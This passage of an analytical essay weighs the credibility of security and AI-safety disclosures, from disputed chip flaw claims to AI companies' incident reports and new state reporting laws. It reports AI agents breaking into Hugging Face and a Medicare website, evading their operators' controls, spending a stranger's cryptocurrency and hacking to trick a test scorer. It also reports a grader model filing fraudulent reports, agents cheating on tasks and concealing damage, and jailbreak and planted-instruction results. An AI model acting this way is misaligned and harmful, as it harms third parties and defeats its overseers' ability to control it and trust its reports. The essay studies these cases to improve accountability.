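Viceroy admitted that it had sold AMD shares short. It told Motherboard that an anonymous source had sent it CTS's findings, and CTS said that Viceroy was not a client. But *More on the research firm behind the AMD chip flaw reveal* (2018) reports that CTS had shared the findings with paying clients it refused to name. *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018) reports that the company's leaders ended an interview when asked what kind of customer had requested the work. Cutress also noted that a 2018 regulatory filing listed CTS's finance chief as president of a hedge fund. These facts are good grounds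 for suspicion, but they do not prove that CTS bet against AMD.

The flaws were real. Before the announcement, CTS paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, a reported $16,000 to check its work. Trail of Bits confirmed in *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) that the attack code worked on the hardware it tested. It also wrote that there was "no immediate risk of exploitation" for most users, because building usable attack tools would take a great deal of work. A week after the announcement, AMD confirmed all the issues (Cutress, 2018, *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*).

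AMD emphasised that an attacker would first need administrator access, which already gives almost complete control of a computer. That was true and made the flaws much less alarming than Viceroy had claimed, but it was also the description most favourable to AMD. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker with that access could use the flaws to hide from ordinary security software and remain in the machine after its owner reinstalled the operating system.

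The review was useful to readers even though CTS had paid for it, partly because some of its conclusions hurt CTS. AMD itself cited the review to show how hard an attack would be. CTS also asked the security company Check Point Research to verify the flaws. The company's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) reassures readers in a different way, by declaring that the company had no relationship with CTS and had received no payment. The company called the way CTS had published the research very irresponsible, but thought the claims might still deserve attention.

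CTS-Labs defended the short notice by arguing that AMD would need many months, perhaps a year, to fix the flaws, and that customers had a right to know before then. When the interviewers pressed for evidence, CTS-Labs conceded that these were estimates and might be wrong. AMD promised fixes within weeks, and CTS-Labs replied that some were likely to take months. Each company had an interest in its own forecast, since a long delay would justify CTS-Labs's haste and quick fixes would reassure AMD's customers.

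CTS kept the technical details out of its public report, which limited how much it helped attackers but also stopped most researchers from checking its claims. Under Project Zero's current trial policy, CTS could have warned the public within about a week that AMD had an unfixed problem, and still given AMD 90 days before publishing the details.

In both cases the finders were right that the flaws existed, but the short sellers' predictions about the companies' finances were badly inflated. This fits the general pattern that people's interests affect their interpretations and forecasts more than their descriptions of what happened. But two famous cases cannot show how often short sellers' security claims are true, because false claims may have attracted less attention or lost credibility before anyone investigated.

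### Threat reports from security firms

Security firms also publish threat reports, which describe who is attacking whom and how. These reports can contain valuable evidence, but they also advertise the firms' products. Nobody can rerun a past attack like a test, so readers depend more on the firm's records and counting methods.

A security firm mostly sees attacks on customers who can pay it. Suppose attackers target 500 banks and 500 human rights groups in a year, and firms protect 60% of the banks but only 2% of the groups. The firms would see 300 attacks on banks and 10 on human rights groups. Even if they published every case accurately, readers would conclude that banks suffered 97% of the attacks, when the actual share was half.

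A disputed paper about ransomware shows how the method of counting can mislead. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells AI-based security products. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the paper linked 80.83% of recorded attacks to AI.

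Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to ransomware attacks, called the paper ridiculous. He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that it included Emotet, malicious software that he said had not existed for years. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that companies investigating real attacks kept finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates.

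Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, criticised the definition. He said the paper counted an attack as involving AI if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything, and did not explain how it identified such groups. Suppose, for example, that ten groups each carry out 100 attacks, and eight of the groups have each used AI in a single attack. AI played a part in 8 of the 1,000 attacks, or 0.8%, but counting every attack by those eight groups gives 80%.

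Safe Security had an obvious interest in persuading customers that attackers were using AI. The paper's title page showed that two authors worked there. Beaumont said the paper did not declare that its lead author, Siegel, the director of MIT Sloan's cybersecurity research group, sat on Safe Security's advisory board along with other MIT academics. Readers unaware of that tie might have treated the MIT authors as an independent check on the company.

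MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in late 2025 and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title about the broader role of AI in cyberattacks. The withdrawal removed a badly supported figure but did not establish the true one. Beaumont's statement that generative AI ransomware was "not a thing" rested on investigations that most readers could not inspect, and attackers' use of AI may have grown since he made it.

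### Applying these rules to AI

Google already uses coordinated disclosure for some flaws that AI helps to find in ordinary software. Willis notes that Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, is taking part in the early-publicity trial. Applying the procedure to dangerous behaviour by an AI model is harder, because the same model can respond differently each time.

A short test can easily miss a rare behaviour, so a company that wants to dismiss an outside tester's report could repeat the test a few times, see nothing and announce that it failed to reproduce the problem. A fair check needs enough runs to detect the behaviour at the rate the tester reported.

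A fix is also harder to verify. A company could train its model to refuse the tester's exact requests and leave the underlying weakness in place. Similarly, training Claude on scenarios like the blackmail test improved its results on that test more than elsewhere. An outside security firm verified that the software updates for the heart devices worked. AI companies could ask an outside tester to try new variations of a reported problem before they call it fixed.

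Reporting a flaw privately is more complicated when it affects many companies. HiddenLayer's technique from April 2025 worked on models from all the major companies, so warning only one would have left the others' users exposed. Many businesses also build products on another company's model. They have to wait for that company's fix, as a phone company waits for a chip maker's, and would benefit from an early announcement that gave no details of the attack.

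Outside testers also need protection from lawsuits. Green writes that he delayed publishing his account partly because of the dispute between St. Jude and the two firms, although the experts' findings were already public. An AI company could offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules. If the rules required testers to notify the company privately, those with a stake would have a reason to do so. The promise would not have to cover everything a tester tells investors, so a short seller could still face a lawsuit over a misleading forecast.

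The official advisories on the heart devices list MedSec as the finder but omit its share of Muddy Waters's profits. The omission did little harm because the manufacturer had confirmed the flaws. A similar omission would matter more in a report about an AI model that nobody outside the company could test. A standard form for AI flaw reports could include a question about the reporter's interests along with the technical facts.

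| Possible question on an AI flaw report | What the answer would help readers judge |
|---|---|
| Which model version, settings and inputs did you use? | Whether others can repeat the test |
| How many runs did you make, and how many showed the flaw? | How often it occurs under those conditions |
| What did you observe, and what do you expect to follow? | Which claims are forecasts |
| When did you tell the maker, and what deadline did you set? | Whether the maker had a fair chance to respond |
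| Do you have a bet on any affected company's share price, and how large is it? | How much you gain if people believe the report |
| Do you sell a remedy or a competing product? | Whether fear of the flaw could bring you customers |
| Who has checked the result, and who paid them? | Whether the report has independent support |

Reporters should give definite answers to the financial questions, because saying they "may have" an interest doesn't establish whether they do. The company should answer similar questions when it rates the severity of its own model's flaw. Neither side should use the other's answers to decide whether to look into the report, since a rule excluding finders with a financial stake would have excluded MedSec.

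## Checking the record of AI companies on their own models

A company's past reports help readers judge how far to trust its next one. Readers can score each past report on whether the event or ability it described was real, whether the company stated the severity correctly, and whether the company told the people affected in time for them to act.

The best-known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. A modest warning that proves correct gets little attention, and nobody can count incidents that companies have kept hidden. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a broader catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but it records misbehaviour rather than warnings, so it can't show how often companies' warnings are wrong.

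This sample leaves out Anthropic's blackmail tests, which outsiders have repeated, and the cryptography statement of December 2026, which is too recent to score. It also leaves out incidents in tests that the testing firm Irregular ran, because they are part of Irregular's record too.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI released only a small version at first, warning that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It also called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. Many headlines did not include that doubt. OpenAI published the model's most famous sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, with a note that it had taken ten tries.

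OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The initial version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

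When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its research partners, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for text from the version released in August. The version OpenAI had held back was therefore only slightly more persuasive than the one already public.

The ability was real, but OpenAI overestimated the danger from this model. A lack of misuse could also mean the staged release worked, though the students' copy makes that less likely. The kind of misuse OpenAI predicted occurred later. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its newer models without gaining much of an audience.

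OpenAI had a possible financial motive for the warning. It was a non-profit in February 2019, and the next month it set up a company that could take investors' money. The warning made its research famous at a useful moment, but it also drew ridicule from other researchers, whom OpenAI needed to recruit.

### The AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each attack. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and notified the organisations and the authorities while it investigated.

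Critics asked for evidence. Anthropic had named no victims and had not published the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that security firms usually share so that others can search their own records. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which gave away its models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

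Anthropic also had to correct its announcement within a day, changing its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake made the attack sound far faster than it was. But Anthropic volunteered that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which was an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left that out.

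The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps, and the AI carries out 900 routine scans while people choose the target, build the tools and decide what to steal. The AI has done 90% of the steps but perhaps little of the work that requires skill. Readers could not recalculate the share by another method, because they did not have Anthropic's records.

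In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone directing them, which supports the claim that AI can run most of an attack. This makes Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign more plausible, but it does not confirm that the campaign happened, who was behind it or how much of it the AI did. Readers still depend mainly on Anthropic for that information.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The company gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix their products first. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old.

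More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not describe them safely. Instead it published cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints, of some of the unpublished reports. Once a report is released, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches. A match would prove that Anthropic had written the report by April, but not that the flaw in it is serious. Anthropic had also paid security experts to review 198 of the reports, and in 89% of cases they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model.

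Outside maintainers had mixed results:

- Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, and rated 180 of them as high severity. An earlier Claude model had found 22 in a previous version. Mozilla had little to gain from exaggerating the number of holes in its own browser.
- Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received a Mythos analysis that listed five "confirmed" flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he thought AI tools in general were much better at finding flaws than older software.

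The two results are compatible. Other people had already searched curl heavily with AI tools, so there may have been less left to find, and the result from one project is weak evidence about others.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, and the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

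The security company AISLE disputed how special Anthropic's Mythos model was, showing that small, cheap models could also spot several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave those models the relevant pieces of code, whereas Mythos had to find that code among millions of lines. AISLE also sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's.

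Anthropic was right about the ability, and it warned people before a general release. Its claim about severity held up well for Firefox but poorly for curl.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of a company's report about its own models, because the victim published first, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and told the police, but did not know which model the attacker had used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

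| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
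| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its report |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish separate reports |

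Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on an OpenAI conference talk and dates the company's enquiry as a customer to 16 July.

The two companies' records are very strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, because they match in ways that would be extremely unlikely if somebody else had done it. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and its own investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server.

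Some early doubts were reasonable. The security firm Truesec warned in July that the dispute over regulating open models had probably influenced both companies' messages, and that the story might be marketing or a way to deflect attention from poor security. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it did have an interest. It reported that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack and that an open model had done the analysis. This suited its business but doesn't affect the evidence about who broke in.

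Critics also pressed OpenAI for details. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at a competitor. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) noted that at the end of July, Hugging Face's account was 23 pages long, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement.

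OpenAI's full report followed in August. The company's agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

In July OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. About five weeks later, an outside review by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research left OpenAI's description of events at Hugging Face intact but changed the explanation of the agents' motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers even if it checked how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of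 the scorer made no such check. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The review was less independent than a regulator's inspection would have been. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting reviewers had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. One of the three reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, had publicly listed 13 points he wanted OpenAI to explain, so OpenAI had not simply chosen sympathetic reviewers.

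The review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the early warnings, so readers have mainly OpenAI's word that it did not know about the attack until 20 July. OpenAI had a reason to say this even though losing track of its own agents is embarrassing, because it could have faced accusations of a cover-up if it had known and kept quiet. Its enquiry to Hugging Face as a worried customer is better evidence that it did not know, since Hugging Face received it.

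OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also claimed that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how far the set-up encouraged the attack.

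The phrase "going rogue" can serve a company's interests. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objected that the phrase puts the blame on the model instead of the people who ran the experiment. OpenAI's August report partly addresses this objection by describing at length the warnings the company missed.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the intrusion, but only about a day of it came after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI acted quickly once it investigated, but it had been missing signs of trouble since May.

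### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI was much slower with a smaller incident in Australia. On 19 June 2026 one of its agents, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

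OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching records of past tests and training. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It emailed an inbox that collects security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and about two weeks to reach the public.

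The government therefore caused some of the delay, but most of it was OpenAI's responsibility. The company could have telephoned the government after breaking into its website. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that the company took too long.

OpenAI seems to have described the severity fairly. It said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its website.

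### OpenAI's 19 published cases

OpenAI began regularly publishing safety incidents involving its own models only after a group of outside researchers revealed that its agents had misbehaved on the public internet. OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents, as Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published six cases and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

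By 16 October the list had 19 cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), they dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four most recently added cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to complete a task.

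The 6 October case, in which a model that grades other models tried to submit fraudulent reports, became public within ten days. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has become faster, because a list from 16 October can only include October incidents that became public quickly. A fair comparison would require counting, in 2027, how many October incidents took months to become public.

The list may make OpenAI look worse than less open companies, because it includes cases that OpenAI found by searching its old records and that nobody else had noticed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 may likewise make Anthropic look worse than less open companies.

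### Claims that a model is safe

Companies can also say too little in the reports on biological-weapon and hacking evaluations that they publish to justify releasing a model. Stein-Perlman (2025) examined such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why the results meant the model was safe.

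OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, but did not explain what score would have put the model above it. DeepMind published the results of six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

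If no result would have led a company to call its model dangerous, it would have been just as likely to reassure the public about a dangerous model as about a safe one, so its reassurance isn't evidence that the model is safe. Readers can't tell how close a company is to this situation unless it states, before testing, what score would count as failing.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had got 0.51 from an older Claude model on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Meta's models scored 5% on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers raised the score to 100% with a better set-up.

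A single-attempt score can also badly understate the danger, because someone who can recognise a good answer needs only one. On one test, a DeepMind model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company let it try several times. A model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten.

Stein-Perlman runs websites that criticise AI companies' safety practices, so he has a reason to find fault. But his examples come from the companies' own documents, and he accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its models were safe in that respect. He argues that the companies had not shown their models to be safe, which is different from showing that the models were dangerous.

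### More exaggeration or more delay

| Report | Was it real? | Was the severity right? | Was it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, the ability was | Overstated for that model | Yes, before the full release |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Plausible, but mainly on Anthropic's word | Disputed, and Anthropic corrected one exaggeration | Victims heard during the investigation, the public after two months |
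| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Yes | Right for Firefox, too high for curl | Yes, before a general release |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, both companies' records agree | Largely right, but the motive changed | A day after OpenAI investigated, after weeks of missed signs |
| Medicare, 2026 | Yes, the agency confirmed the flaw | Apparently right | No, 83 days late |
| Rest of OpenAI's 19 cases | Probably, mainly on OpenAI's word | OpenAI rated them itself | Mostly months late |

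None of the events or abilities in the table has turned out to be invented. More cases were reported late than were exaggerated, but mostly because OpenAI's list includes so many late ones. If that list counts as one report, three reports were late and three contained at least some exaggeration.

The exaggerations are in reports about what a model can do or how attackers used it, and the long delays are in reports about damage that a company's own agents did to others. This pattern fits the companies' interests, because a powerful ability helps to sell a product, while a break-in brings lawsuits and angry governments.

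Another, more innocent explanation is that a company knows about a new ability because it has just tested for it, but may discover an incident only by searching old records. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach. Poor monitoring could explain that delay, but not the 29 days that followed.

Dates are also easier to check than severity, so critics can prove a delay more easily than an exaggeration. A reader who hears about a dangerous new ability therefore has most reason to doubt its claimed severity. When a company discloses an incident, it is more useful to ask when the company first knew and what else it has not yet found.

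### What the reporting laws require

Three US states have passed laws that require some of these reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing such a system, including who receives the reports, whether an event must already have caused harm, and how authorities enforce the requirement. These three choices affect how much readers learn.

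| State | Main duties for large developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

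The New York dates and deadlines are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit rule is from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not count. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident counts, because agents got around OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify their own records, but nobody was hurt.

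A duty to report incidents makes a company's silence more informative, if the company is likely to obey it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company had a serious incident in the past year, and that the company would never report an incident that didn't happen.

| Chance that the company reports a real incident | Belief after silence |
|---|---|
| 30%, with no duty | 15% |
| 90%, with an enforced duty | 2.4% |
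| 45%, with the same duty but a company that notices only half of its incidents | 12% |

The last row matters because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A company with weak monitoring can therefore avoid the duty to report an incident by not noticing it. If the law had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed the deadline because it took 29 days to report the breach after finding it, but the weeks before it found the breach would not have counted.

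Readers can also learn from a company's silence only if they would know about a report had the company made one. Companies in California report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law keeps those reports out of public records. The office will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. An official there can learn something from a company's silence, but a customer cannot, because the company might have reported an incident privately.

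A compulsory report is harder to dismiss as advertising than a voluntary one, because the company did not choose the occasion or the deadline. It is also weaker evidence of honesty, as are the side-effect reports that drug manufacturers must file. A cautious company may report doubtful cases to avoid a fine, so a report does not necessarily describe something serious. The company still chooses the wording, but California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate the risk or downplay it.

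The fines are small for the largest companies. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The risk of a scandal or lawsuit over a hidden incident is probably a stronger reason to comply.

Illinois's audits could find incidents that a company has missed or left out, as British inspectors found Roche's unprocessed reports by visiting the company. That depends on whether auditors can search the records of internal tests, where both the Hugging Face and the Medicare break-ins began. An auditor who checked only for a reporting procedure would have found little wrong at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

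## Checking the record of rivals, testing firms and safety organisations

Readers can score reports from rivals, testing firms and safety organisations on accuracy and severity, as they would an AI company's own reports. Most of these groups need a company's permission to examine its models closely.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests.

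The praise for o3 deserves more weight than the criticism of the other three models, because Anthropic gained nothing by ranking a competitor's model above its own flagship. Anthropic had presumably also used similar tests while developing Claude, which would give Claude an advantage in the comparison.

OpenAI found that Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflicted. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude refused up to 70% of the questions but made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models. A competitor could describe that as caution or as a product that won't answer. In tests for scheming, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

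Neither company attacked the other's findings. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had released since the tests, was less prone to flattery and harder to misuse. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* mentions that Anthropic had by then withdrawn OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use. An OpenAI co-founder told TechCrunch, however, that the dispute had nothing to do with the tests.

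Anthropic and OpenAI had reasons to be lenient, since each was about to publish test results on the other's models. Both reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). That conclusion suited both companies, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's ranking of o3.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

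A government can have a stake in a rivalry between companies. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 tests. Two months earlier, the Trump administration had instructed the centre in its AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models, so a national interest determined the subject of the evaluation.

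When prompted using a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

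The measurements are fairly believable. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat such tests, including researchers in China who would want to refute the American results. DeepSeek itself wrote in *Nature* that month that its R1 model was only moderately safe without an added system to control risks.

Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general does not follow from the measurements, because the evaluation tested only one company's models. In January 2025, the technology company Cisco tested several models with 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, but Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it had an interest in finding weaknesses, but it had no obvious reason to make an American model look almost as bad as a Chinese one.

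The evaluation also reported that one American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This may be true, but it suggests that the Commerce Department wanted the report to promote American products as well as describe a danger.

### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating agents

The testing firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 tests, including one for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. That test gives 20 models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios.

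| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of these rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the researchers repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the seven best models were all made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

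Each model's figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add as much as four percentage points. One scenario could therefore account for the whole 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from one scenario. To average 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the scenarios.

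The word "cheating" also covers many kinds of behaviour. In an example from Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. That is a harmful mistake, but many people would call it careless rather than dishonest. The distinction would matter to a researcher studying deception, though it may not matter to a company choosing an agent.

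Gray Swan sells security for AI systems to the kind of company it ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of its 2025 competition to break AI agents, and Anthropic has used a Gray Swan test in its system cards. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are relevant to a ranking that OpenAI leads, but they do not show that anyone adjusted the scores, and Google did not rank well despite its sponsorship.

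Gray Swan may also gain from the low scores it gives. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in the firm's November competition. Gray Swan's list of changes for 2 December includes new results for the same model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with the firm's own protection. The original model's poor score helps to advertise the protected version.

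Gray Swan publishes its methods and the data behind its charts but keeps the test scenarios private so that companies cannot train their models on them. Outsiders can check the averages, but not whether the scenarios are fair or whether an agent cheated in a given run. Gray Swan could let an unpaid reviewer see the scenarios, or publish old ones when it replaces them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's own tests of what models can do. This supports the claim that cheating is common, but not Gray Swan's ranking of companies. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, passes on a broader conclusion about higher-stakes work, which the 25 scenarios did not test. That conclusion is plausible given an Anthropic study from August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which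 models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

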